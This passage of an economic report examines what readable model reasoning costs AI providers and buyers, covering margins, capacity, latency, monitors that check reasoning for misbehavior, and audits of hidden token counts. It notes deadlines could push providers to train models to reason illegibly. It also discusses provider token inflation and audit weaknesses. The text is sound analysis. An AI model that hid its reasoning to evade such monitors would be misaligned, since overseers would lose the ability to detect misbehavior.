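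The cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year while revenue rose by 1,300%. As a share of revenue, the cost therefore fell from nearly 90 cents on the dollar to 15 cents in 2026.

The 85% leaves out several large costs. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists $8.95 billion for all computing and infrastructure and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when Anthropic sells through a cloud company, it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, so that share doesn't reduce Anthropic's gross margin.

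| Costs subtracted from first-half revenue | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 85% |
| Serving customers, plus sales, marketing and partnerships | 66% |
| All computing and infrastructure, including research | 45% |
| All operating expenses | −4% |

Anthropic's margin after paying the clouds lies somewhere between the first two rows, because the second also subtracts its own marketing.

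If computing took 15% of the token price, instead of the 40% assumed so far, a million output tokens at Fable's price would cost Anthropic $6. The clerk's extra 1,500 tokens would cost Anthropic less than a cent, while the software firm paid 6 cents for them. Longer reasoning would also reduce flat-fee margins by less, with the margin on the $20 subscriber falling from $16.04 to $14.24. But 15% is an average across all models, input and output, and subscriptions and token sales. The share for the output of one expensive model could be quite different.

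The average computing cost per dollar of revenue can also be well below the computing cost of each additional dollar. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent an average of 48 cents on computing per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter and its total computing expense rose by about $4.3 billion, or roughly 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Some of the increase went to research, so the 80 cents doesn't measure the cost of serving one more customer, but it suggests that extra computing had become expensive.

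The reason was mostly a shortage of capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came from short-term deals, out of a total that Sacra puts at $9.9 billion. Anthropic says such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing bought under multiyear contracts. The short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations turned a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

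Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Even so, its operating margin before stock-based pay and donations fell only from 19% to 15%. Anthropic could absorb a moderate increase in the cost of reasoning, but not if it also faced a long shortage and further price cuts.

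The public figures for other companies are less detailed. Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's spending on cloud servers had grown faster than its revenue. Microsoft reported a gross margin of 68% for its whole cloud business in the third quarter of 2025, slightly lower than a year earlier because of its spending on AI. That figure covers everything from email to data storage, so it can't show how longer reasoning affects the margin on a Copilot seat.

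### Capacity that costs the same full or empty

Anthropic pays for much of its computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. By early November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted seven infrastructure contracts worth a total of $630 billion in the original filing and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70% of that amount. One equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

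At the end of September, Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of what it owed suppliers over the following year. Kahn points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

Because so much of Anthropic's spending is fixed, the cost of extra reasoning depends on whether it has spare chips. The table shows how its monthly profit changes when legible reasoning adds 1,500 tokens to each of a million questions. The price of $24 per million tokens for short-term computing is an illustrative assumption, 50% above the $16 used before.

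| State of the provider's capacity | Sold at $40 per million | Sold for a flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips it has already paid for | +$60,000 | $0 |
| It buys more at the long-term rate of $16 | +$36,000 | −$24,000 |
| It rents more at the short-term rate of $24 | +$24,000 | −$36,000 |
| It can't get more, and turns away customers who would pay $40 | $0 | −$60,000 |

The first row ignores electricity. In the last row, customers who pay by the token make up the revenue lost from those turned away, but subscribers don't. A provider that runs out of capacity therefore has a strong reason to limit its flat-fee plans first. Anthropic's treatment of Fable 5 fits this pattern.

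In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic mostly fit the third row and sometimes the fourth. Just over half its computing expense was for short-term deals, and Franzen notes that cloud companies had at times refused to supply as much as it wanted. Its large commitments could eventually put it in the first row if demand grows more slowly than capacity. Providing legible reasoning would then cost it almost nothing until it had to decide how much capacity to order next. A developer that expects 4,800 tokens per answer instead of 3,300 needs roughly 45% more capacity for the same number of answers, and has to commit to it years before it knows what customers will pay.

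### Revenue shares, landlords and chip makers

A cloud company can profit from longer reasoning by reselling the developer's model for a share of what customers pay, and by renting chips to the developer. Whether it gains from reselling depends on how the two companies split the revenue and which of them pays for the computing.

Futurum Group, writing before Anthropic's public filing, estimated that OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar of sales made through a cloud partner. OpenAI counts only that share as revenue because it treats Microsoft as the main provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The table compares this arrangement with one in which the cloud company keeps 20% and the developer pays for the computing. It shows where the extra 6 cents that the software firm pays per question goes under each arrangement, with computing at $16 per million. The cloud company's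 20% share is an assumption, and so is Microsoft's paying for the computing on its own sales.

| Per question | Reseller keeps 20%, developer pays for computing | Developer gets 20%, cloud pays for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the extra 6 cents | 4.8 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Cloud's share | 1.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Developer's gain after computing | 2.4 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Cloud's gain after computing | 1.2 cents | 2.4 cents |

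The company that receives a share of revenue without paying for computing gains from every extra token, while the company that pays for computing gains only if its share of the price covers the cost. In the right-hand column, if the price fell below $20 per million tokens, the cloud would start to lose money on each extra token while the developer still profited, so the two would disagree about how long the model should reason. Under a flat fee, extra tokens bring in no extra revenue, and whoever pays for the computing bears the whole cost.

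Microsoft can therefore earn money when an Azure customer's model reasons for longer, and lose money when the same thing happens in a flat-fee Copilot seat. The metering it introduced in December moves more of Copilot's work to usage-based billing, where longer reasoning can earn Microsoft money.

When they rent chips to Anthropic, Amazon and Google gain less directly. If Anthropic has already committed to pay for a block of chips, generating more tokens on them doesn't increase its bill. The cloud provider gains when Anthropic needs more capacity than it has reserved, or when it signs the next contract. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud stood at about $121.3 billion in November.

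Both companies that rent computing to Anthropic also own part of it and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). As part of the April deal, Amazon was investing $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. If absorbing a large reasoning cost lowered Anthropic's value, Amazon's loss on its shares would offset part of what it gained from renting out computing, while an investor without data centers would have no such gain.

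Chip makers earn nothing from the extra tokens a chip generates after they sell it. They gain when longer reasoning leads someone to build more capacity. Much of that money goes to them, because chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, by Tully's estimate. Cloud companies have usually bought that equipment and rented it out, but Anthropic has begun buying some chips itself for data centers that other companies operate. It also leases Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic expects its own infrastructure to replace expensive short-term computing. In exchange for lower costs, it takes on more of the risk that the chips will sit idle.

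### What providers spend on reading the reasoning

Providers also pay for models that check reasoning for signs of misbehavior or misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what this costs. Anthropic's reported expenses combine all computing and infrastructure, and about $6.5 billion of the first-half total falls outside the cost of serving customers. Most of that presumably went to research and training new models. If the $6.5 billion also includes monitoring, the 85% gross margin does not account for monitoring costs.

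We can make a rough estimate from list prices. Suppose a monitor reads all 4,800 tokens that the legible model generates for each of the clerk's questions and returns a one-word verdict. In the table, we assume that computing costs 40% of the list price for input and that the provider checks all one million questions.

| Monitor | Computing cost per month |
|---|---|
| A small model, priced like Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $2,880 |
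| A model as large as the one it checks, priced like Claude Fable 5.2 | $15,360 |
| The same large model, writing 500 tokens of its own reasoning | $23,360 |

Generating the 1,500 extra tokens per question costs the provider $24,000 on the same assumptions. A thorough monitor could therefore double the legibility overhead, while a small one that checked a tenth of the questions would add about 1%. Monitoring agents could cost more, because the monitor may also have to read the files and web pages they used.

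Providers have the same incentive to save on monitoring whether they charge per token or a flat fee. Customers don't pay separately for monitoring in either case, so every dollar saved adds to the provider's margin. Longer reasoning reduces that margin more under a flat fee, because the provider absorbs the cost of generating the extra text as well as monitoring it.

Acting on what monitoring finds can cost a provider more than the monitoring itself. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue ($1.7 billion to $2.3 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. A provider that catches more violations risks losing such revenue, though not all violations would show up in a model's reasoning, and some customers might stay and follow the rules.

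## Who bears the waiting time

Longer reasoning also makes people wait, and no token invoice lists the delay. For a complete answer,

*waiting time = time to the first reasoning token + (output tokens ÷ generation speed) + any check before release*

The first term covers the time a request spends in the queue and the time the model takes to process it. The reasoning and the answer both count as output tokens, because the model has to finish the reasoning before it starts the answer.

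Suppose the model in the clerk's example generates 75 tokens per second. The cheapest setup then takes 44 seconds to generate its 3,300 tokens, and the legible one takes 64 seconds to generate its 4,800, so legibility adds 20 seconds. If the program displays the answer while the model is still writing it, as many do, the clerk sees the first word after about 40 seconds with the cheapest setup and 60 with the legible one, so the added wait is still about 20 seconds.

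Large models often run more slowly than that. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. At 53 tokens per second, the extra 1,500 tokens would take 28 seconds.

A provider that switched to the 3,300-token unreadable setup could keep the money it saved by leaving its price unchanged. The clerk would still get the answer 20 seconds sooner, as long as each token took no longer to generate. Customers who can't see the reasoning may therefore prefer the unreadable version even at the same price.

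### Phone calls and overnight jobs

At $40 per million tokens and 75 tokens per second, a model generates $10.80 worth of output an hour. If an hour of the clerk's time is worth more than that, the extra wait costs more than the extra tokens. At an assumed $30 an hour, 20 seconds of the clerk's time costs nearly 17 cents, while the tokens generated in those 20 seconds cost 6 cents.

Over a million questions, the delay comes to about 5,600 hours, or $167,000. Each of the 2,000 clerks in the earlier example would spend an extra 2 hours and 47 minutes a month waiting. The software firm pays for the tokens, and the insurer pays for the clerks' waiting time. If the insurer pays clerks by the claim, however, the clerks bear the loss because they earn less. If clerks use two thirds of the waiting time productively, its cost falls to about $56,000, slightly less than the cost of the tokens.

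People can do little else while they wait on the phone. If the software firm built an automated phone agent on the same model, a caller would hear 60 seconds of silence instead of 40. Many callers would hang up in either case, so the firm would have to make the model reason less or pay for a faster service. If a clerk handles the call using the claims program, both the clerk and the caller wait, and the caller has no contract with anyone who could shorten the delay.

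Some voice services charge by time instead of tokens. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for an active session with its GPT-Live voice models and 2 cents a minute on standby, according to *Flagship models*, its late-2026 price list. An extra 20-second pause would cost the customer 1.7 cents if it counted as active time and 0.7 cents if it counted as standby. OpenAI would pay for the computing.

The 20 seconds may not matter overnight. If the insurer wants a million old claims reviewed by morning, the software firm can run many of them at once, and nobody is waiting for any particular claim.

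An agent whose steps depend on each other has to run them one after another. With the shorter reasoning, 500 steps at 44 seconds each take about 6 hours. With the longer reasoning, at 64 seconds each, they take nearly 9. A job started at 11 p.m. would finish just after 5 a.m. in the first case and just before 8 a.m. in the second, so the delay matters only if someone needs the result before 8.

### What it costs to go faster

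In September 2026, OpenAI charged twice the standard price for GPT-6 Astra in fast mode and half for batch or flex processing. Batch customers submit a file of requests and collect the results later. Flex customers send requests individually but accept that some will fail when OpenAI is short of capacity. According to OpenAI's *Flex processing*, customers don't pay for these failed requests but have to try again.

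OpenAI has since kept the half-price batch service and the double-price fast mode for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is winding down flex and won't add it to new models. Customers who can wait now get 30% off for background requests with a two-hour completion window, or 40% off with an eight-hour window. The new Ultrafast service costs three times the standard price, rising to six times from March 2027.

The table applies these prices to the clerk's 1,500 extra tokens. It assumes a standard speed of 75 tokens per second, a fast mode 2.5 times as fast, and an Ultrafast mode at 750 tokens per second, the highest speed OpenAI has advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol.

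| GPT-6.2 Astra service | Output price per million | Extra cost per question | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | $0.030 | None if the batch finishes on time |
| Background, 8-hour window | $24 | $0.036 | None if it finishes on time |
| Background, 2-hour window | $28 | $0.042 | None if it finishes on time |
| Standard | $40 | $0.060 | 20 seconds |
| Fast | $80 | $0.120 | 8 seconds |
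| Ultrafast until 28 February 2027 | $120 | $0.180 | 2 seconds |
| Ultrafast from 1 March 2027 | $240 | $0.360 | 2 seconds |

For a million questions a month, readable reasoning costs an extra $30,000 in batch and $360,000 on Ultrafast from March. Customers who need answers quickly pay the most for it, even though the text is the same.

Fast mode can more than make up for the delay. It would generate all 4,800 tokens in about 26 seconds, well under the 44 seconds that the unreadable version takes at standard speed. The price of the output would double from 19.2 to 38.4 cents, so the firm would pay an extra 19.2 cents to save 38 seconds, or $18 per hour of waiting avoided. That rate is the same for reasoning of any length, because the extra charge and the time saved are both proportional to the number of tokens. For clerks at $30 an hour, fast mode is worth it if they have nothing else to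 do while they wait. But the software firm would pay for it and the insurer would get the time back, so the firm has little reason to buy it unless it can charge the insurer more.

Anthropic uses the same multiple. Fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 costs $80 per million output tokens and, according to Anthropic, runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $40 in fast mode, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the same as Fable at standard speed. A customer with $40 to spend per million output tokens can therefore choose between Fable, the stronger model, and Opus, the faster one.

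Anthropic says fast mode mainly speeds up generation, not the time to the first token. This suits long reasoning, since nearly all of the clerk's wait comes from generation. However, fast mode has its own limit on output tokens per minute, and longer reasoning reaches it sooner. When that happens, the customer's software has to wait for capacity or fall back to standard speed.

### Reserving capacity

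Larger customers can also reserve capacity so that busy periods affect them less. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes reservations measured in dollars per minute. A customer that reserves $2 a minute can use $2 worth of tokens, at list prices, each minute. If it uses $2.75 worth, it pays the normal rate for the extra 75 cents' worth.

Suppose the million monthly questions all arrive during about 10,000 working minutes, or 100 a minute. At $40 per million tokens, their output costs $13.20 a minute with the shorter reasoning and $19.20 with the legible version. A firm that reserves enough capacity for every question would therefore need another $6 worth a minute for legible reasoning. But it would also pay for that capacity at night and on weekends, for a total of 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. If reserved capacity has the same price per token, the extra capacity costs $259,200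 a month, more than four times the $60,000 that the extra tokens cost without a reservation.

The firm could instead keep its $13.20 reservation and pay the normal rate for the rest. It would pay $60,000 for the extra tokens, but at the busiest times nearly a third of its traffic would have no reserved capacity.

Other sellers measure reserved capacity in tokens, and output uses it up faster than input. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which covers models older than GPT-5.6, counts one GPT-5.4 output token as six input tokens and requires customers to reserve for at least 30 days. Microsoft counts one GPT-4.1 output token as four input tokens on its Azure cloud. Both ratios match the ratio of the model's output price to its input price.

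According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), Amazon instead lets customers reserve different amounts of input and output capacity, and sends anything beyond the reservation to its ordinary pay-as-you-go service. If the reasoning grew by half, a customer could buy more output capacity without also paying for input capacity it didn't need.

All of these companies sell reserved capacity in tokens per minute. If a model's reasoning becomes longer after the customer has signed, the same reservation covers fewer questions, and the customer has to buy more capacity or join the ordinary queue.

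### What the service agreements promise

Service agreements mostly commit providers to keeping the service running and, for some customers, to generating text at a minimum speed. A provider can meet both commitments even if its model takes twice as long to answer.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* commits to 99.9% uptime and "99% > 80 tokens per second" for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for Enterprise customers. According to a footnote, OpenAI calculates the speed from the median request in each five-minute period. This appears to mean that the median must exceed 80 tokens per second in 99% of those periods. If so, half the requests in any period can be slower, and the median can miss the target for about seven hours in a 30-day month.

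OpenAI also commits to a much lower speed than it advertises. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed is about 54 tokens per second, so a fast mode 2.5 times as quick would reach about 134. The committed speed of 80 is only 1.5 times the standard, and OpenAI could charge double for it without breaking its agreement.

OpenAI doesn't specify on that page whether reasoning tokens count towards the speed, but they almost certainly do. It sets the same target of 80 tokens per second for o3, which reasons before answering, and for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. If only the visible answer counted, the clerk's legible setup would deliver 300 tokens in 64 seconds, or fewer than 5 per second, and a reasoning model could hardly ever meet the target. If hidden reasoning counts, a provider that generates 1,500 extra tokens at 80 per second still meets the target, while the user waits another 19 seconds.

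| What the provider commits to | Effect of longer reasoning | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | None, because a slow answer isn't an outage | Customer |
| Tokens per second | None, if reasoning tokens count | Customer |
| Time to the first reasoning token | None, because the model starts just as soon | Customer |
| Time to the first word of the answer | The provider may miss the target | Provider, up to the agreed compensation |
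| Time to the finished answer | The provider may miss the target | Provider, up to the agreed compensation |

OpenAI's published fast-mode and Scale Tier terms contain only the first two commitments, and they don't always apply to its newest models. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, GPT-6 Astra has no latency agreement in fast mode. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, some Enterprise contracts provide service credits when OpenAI misses a latency target. OpenAI may also process some requests at standard speed if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, according to its *Fast mode* page. The customer pays only the standard price for those requests but waits longer for them.

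Anthropic commits to less. *Service tiers* describes Anthropic's standard service as "best-effort". Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, which aimed for 99.5% uptime and never covered Opus 5.5 or the other recent models on its list of exceptions. The "up to 2.5x" in its description of fast mode is a maximum, so it doesn't protect customers whose requests run more slowly.

Microsoft offers no latency agreement for its standard service but sets a latency target for each model in its priority and provisioned services. In 2025, the target for o4-mini, a reasoning model, was more than 66 tokens per second, which measures speed but not the length of the output.

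Compensation can be small compared with the cost of waiting. Under Microsoft's general agreement for online services, customers may be eligible for a credit towards part of their monthly fee if Microsoft misses a service level. According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, the credit for Azure's OpenAI models is 10% of the monthly charge when uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% when it falls below 99%. Suppose the claims program ran on Azure with a monthly bill of $192,000 and went down for one working hour. The software firm could claim a $19,200 credit, but 2,000 idle clerks would cost the insurer up to $60,000.

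Customers have also had trouble finding out whether a provider met its speed target. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked how to measure latency under the tier now called fast mode. An employee replied that OpenAI was building a dashboard for customers who qualified for the service-level agreement. Another participant suggested that customers would have to route all their requests through their own software and time them.

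The slow services come closest to having a deadline for finished work. OpenAI aims to complete batch requests within 24 hours. After that, it cancels any unfinished requests and charges only for the completed ones. If longer reasoning pushed a batch past the deadline, OpenAI would lose some revenue and possibly the computing it had spent on half-finished answers. The customer would have to resubmit the cancelled requests and wait again.

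The connection can also fail during a very long live request, before the answer arrives. OpenAI's *Background mode* lets customers start a job and check on it later, so a lost connection doesn't stop the work. But the first token takes longer to arrive than in a live request, according to the May 2026 version of the guide.

A provider that guaranteed the clerk a finished answer within 50 seconds would protect the clerk from delay by taking on the risk of long reasoning itself. At 75 tokens per second, the 3,300-token setup would meet the deadline and the 4,800-token one wouldn't. The provider could use faster chips or turn down the effort, but the deadline would also give it a reason to train the model to reason in a form that people couldn't read.

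### Hidden reasoning and checks before release

Recent Claude models leave their reasoning out of the reply by default, which Anthropic says "reduces latency, not cost". The answer starts to arrive sooner because Anthropic's servers don't have to send a readable version of the reasoning first.

Omitting the summary probably saves little time. Anthropic says that summaries add little delay, and in the clerk's example the model would still need 60 seconds to generate its reasoning before it could begin the answer. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the 20 seconds that legibility adds. A summary also gives the clerk something to read during the wait, so omitting it could make the program feel slower even if the answer arrived slightly earlier. A customer who wants a much shorter wait has to lower the effort setting or pay for faster generation.

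Safety checks delay the user only if the provider waits for the result. Suppose a monitor takes one second to check the 4,800 tokens the model wrote for the clerk. If the program holds back the whole answer until the check is done, the first word appears after 65 seconds instead of 60. The check adds one second, and the other four are the time the model takes to write the answer, which the clerk could otherwise have read as it was written. A monitor that wrote 500 tokens of its own reasoning at 75 per second would add almost 7 seconds more. The provider could save some of this time by having the monitor read the reasoning while the model writes the answer.

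Checking the model's reasoning before releasing an answer delays every user, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. If the monitor checks the reasoning an hour later, users don't wait, but any harmful answer has already reached someone, and whoever it might harm bears the risk until the provider notices.

Anthropic seems to use both kinds of check. On Fable 5.2, it automatically sends many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. It has to do this before the customer gets a complete answer. Its safety monitoring of stored conversations can run later, without delaying anyone.

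A later check may be good enough for the clerk's question, since an insurer can usually correct a wrong decision on a claim. A check afterwards would come too late for an agent about to delete files or send money abroad. Stopping such an agent for 7 seconds before each of 50 actions would add almost 6 minutes to the job. If only two of those actions were irreversible, the provider could check those two in advance and the other 48 afterwards, which would cut the delay to 14 seconds.

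## What business buyers can demand and check

The insurer in the running example may want readable reasoning so that it can show how the claims program reached its recommendation if someone disputes a rejected claim. A contract could promise the insurer a summary of the reasoning, the raw text, stored records, or the right to have an outsider inspect them. Few of these were on sale in 2026, and none had its own published price.

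| What the contract secures | Available in 2026? | Separate price | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes, from Anthropic and OpenAI | None, where offered | The original wording and length |
| Raw reasoning | With open-weight models, but not through Claude's or OpenAI's normal settings | None published | Nothing, if the provider returns all of it |
| Stored records | Token counts, request IDs and, from Anthropic, an encrypted copy | None published | Any reasoning the buyer can read |
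| Outside inspection | By private arrangement | None published | Depends on the terms |

Summaries of the reasoning are the easiest option for buyers to get, but also the least reliable. Anthropic warned in an October 2025 guide that its way of summarising could change, so a buyer that depends on summaries would want the contract to define what they must include.

In the same guide, Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, "in rare cases", to contact its sales team, but gave no price. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still returned its full reasoning to everyone. By late 2026, Anthropic's guide said that no display setting returns the raw text. A private agreement may still be possible, but the buyer would have to negotiate it without a public price.

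Giving a customer the raw reasoning would take almost no extra computing, because the model has already written it. A high price would mostly reflect the risk that the customer would leak the reasoning or train a rival model on it.

Anthropic provides an encrypted copy of its models' reasoning so that conversations can continue. To use that copy in a dispute, a buyer would need a contract clause requiring Anthropic to decrypt it on request, and perhaps to keep the ability to do so after retiring the model.

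Outsiders have inspected raw reasoning, as METR did for its pilot risk assessment, but the developers arranged that access themselves. The insurer is further from the reasoning than a direct customer because its contract is with the software firm, which can't pass on rights it never obtained from the provider. If the firm buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon's contract may need the clause too.

### Whether buyers would pay extra

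The best test of demand would be to sell the same model with and without readable reasoning, at different prices. The main providers' price lists don't include this choice, so they can't show how much a buyer would pay for readable reasoning.

Buyers complain about AI mostly because of its cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's Sam Altman called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In July, Axios reported that customers seemed much more interested in price than before. This suggests many buyers would resist a surcharge for readable reasoning. But the survey's finding is about savings, and a company disappointed by its savings might still pay for reasoning it could audit.

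Buyers who want to read all of a model's reasoning can already do so by running an open-weight model themselves, usually for less money. Yet open-weight models received just under 4% of spending on Vercel's service in June 2026, while most of the spending went to models that hide their reasoning. This doesn't show how much buyers would pay for visible reasoning, because they may have valued it but valued better answers more.

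The insurer would also have to pay people to read the reasoning. At three quarters of a word per token, 4,500 tokens come to about 3,400 words, which take 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the reader earns $30 an hour, each case costs $7 to read, more than a hundred times the 6 cents that legibility adds to the token bill. Reading one case in a thousand would cost about $7,000 a month.

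For most buyers, readable reasoning would be useful in a few disputed cases, or as material for an automated checker. If an error costs $300 to fix, readable reasoning at 6 cents a question pays for itself when it prevents one error in 5,000 questions, before counting the cost of reading it. An insurer could test on past claims whether it prevents that many errors.

### The surcharge for keeping data in a region

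Buyers pay a separate, visible charge for another compliance feature, having their data processed in a chosen region. OpenAI charges 10% extra for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. If the claims program's monthly output bill is $192,000, the surcharge is $19,200, and the buyer can decide whether regional processing is worth that much.

A similar surcharge could pay for readable reasoning. A 10% surcharge on the $132,000 bill for the shorter, unreadable version would raise $13,200. The extra tokens would cost the provider $24,000 at the assumed $16 per million, so the surcharge would cover just over half. At $6 per million, the rate implied by Anthropic's average margin, they would cost $9,000, which the surcharge would more than cover.

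The comparison fails mainly because a provider can't easily offer legible reasoning to some customers and not others. It can run the same model in Germany for one customer and in the United States for another, but how a model reasons depends on its training. Offering both legible and illegible reasoning would probably mean maintaining two models, or adding a second model to translate. As long as all customers use the same legible model, none of them can save money by opting out.

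Customers also buy regional processing largely to meet their own obligations. Part of the benefit of legible reasoning goes to people outside the contract, such as those a misbehaving agent might harm, and a buyer has no commercial reason to pay for that part.

The surcharge might also be too small to persuade a provider to release raw reasoning. A provider worried about rivals copying a model worth billions of dollars is unlikely to do so for an extra $19,200 a month. It would want strict limits on who could read and store the text, and might accept a vetted auditor more readily than thousands of customers.

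Regional processing can come with restrictions as well as a surcharge. According to the same price list, GPT-6 Astra customers who keep their data in the EU can't use fast mode. A provider that offered raw reasoning might likewise restrict it to certain models or services.

OpenAI has also put a price on information it gets from customers. Those who adapted its o4-mini model to their own needs paid $16 per million output tokens, or $8 if they agreed to share data. OpenAI is winding down that service, but it shows that a contract can price access to information separately from computing.

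### Counting tokens that the buyer can't see

A customer who pays by the token for hidden reasoning has to trust the provider's count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says that hidden reasoning accounts for over 90% of the tokens in many leading models. It cites a test run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. If hidden reasoning made up 60% of that cost, overstating the hidden token count by 30% would have added about $12,000.

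*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside auditor to check the token count without reading all the hidden reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines coded versions of these embeddings into one short code, which commits the provider to a particular text. The auditor requests a random sample and checks that it matches the code. The auditor also uses small neural networks to assess whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

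CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses when fake tokens outnumbered real ones by three to one, but only 40.1% when 10% of tokens were forged. Honest reasoning can also look suspicious, because models explore ideas that they don't use. In separate tests of the two relevance checks, 12% and 17% of honest samples failed. The full procedure gives the provider more chances to pass, but if the provider still fails, the user may ask it to disclose the original text.

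The provider has to produce the embeddings and answer the auditor's requests, which reveals some information about the hidden reasoning. In a test on mathematical reasoning, a language model used the sampled material to reconstruct much of the meaning of the hidden blocks, though not their wording. A provider that hides its model's reasoning from competitors might object.

PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, needs no access to the reasoning during an audit. A small model reads the question and the answer and estimates how many reasoning tokens the audited model used to produce that answer. The researchers trained the small model on examples whose full reasoning was available, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true number.

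| Type of question | Estimates within 33% | Error in the total over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 7.8% |
| Medical | 59.7% | 16.7% |

These results are for the version of PALACE that did best on maths. More than a third of its maths estimates were wrong by more than 33%, so it would be a poor check on one of the clerk's questions. It could miss a provider reporting 4,500 reasoning tokens when the model had used 3,000. Many errors cancel out over a month's questions, so the method is better suited to checking a whole invoice. However, auditing a closed model requires genuine samples of its reasoning, which only the provider can supply.

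Even visible text can have more than one token count, because a model can split the same word in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might generate as two tokens and a dishonest provider might report as four, doubling what the customer pays for the word.

The researchers propose charging by the character. If a token averages four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters, and the provider gains nothing by splitting words into more tokens. They prove that only a price proportional to the number of characters fully removes this incentive. When the reasoning is hidden, the buyer can't count the characters either, so someone would still have to inspect the text.

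Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for the same kind of cheating. The auditor needs the text and the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. From these, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for that text and keeps a running score:

*new score = old score × (1 + weight × (reported tokens − expected tokens))*

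The score starts at 1, and the auditor flags the provider if it goes above 20. For an honest provider, the differences average out to zero, so the score does not tend to grow and has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. If the weight is 0.05 and the provider adds exactly one token to every answer, the score grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 answers. In the researchers' experiments, the test detected misreporting within about 70 answers.

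The test is practical for an open-weight model because the auditor can run a copy to get the probabilities. To apply it to a closed model's hidden reasoning, the auditor would need privileged access to both the model and the reasoning text.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found in *Token Inflation* (2026) that a dishonest provider can beat CoIn, PALACE and the statistical test because all three rely on evidence the provider controls. An audit clause is therefore much stronger if it gives the auditor evidence the provider can't alter.

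Buyers could, for example, demand a receipt tied to the computation. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the provider issues an authenticated record for each request it accepts and must later show that the metered tokens match what the model did. The provider can run the checks in protected hardware, or commit to the evidence and produce a proof if someone asks for an audit. With signed receipts, the system kept 94% to 107% of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, about a thousandth of the 64 seconds the clerk waits. The added computation seems small enough, but a provider still has to agree to adopt the system.

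A correct receipt can include unnecessary tokens, because the model did generate them. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines providers that make a model write more than it needs to, and applies its audit to 15 third-party services. To detect this padding, a buyer has to compare cost and quality across whole tasks.

### The GPT-5.6 complaint

A buyer can learn a lot from ordinary usage records, as a customer's complaint about GPT-5.6 in July 2026 shows. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the operator of a site where language models play chess reported being charged for far more output than the models had generated. Each request asked for a single move, so nearly all the output was reasoning and the totals were easy to compare. For one four-character move, the record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens.

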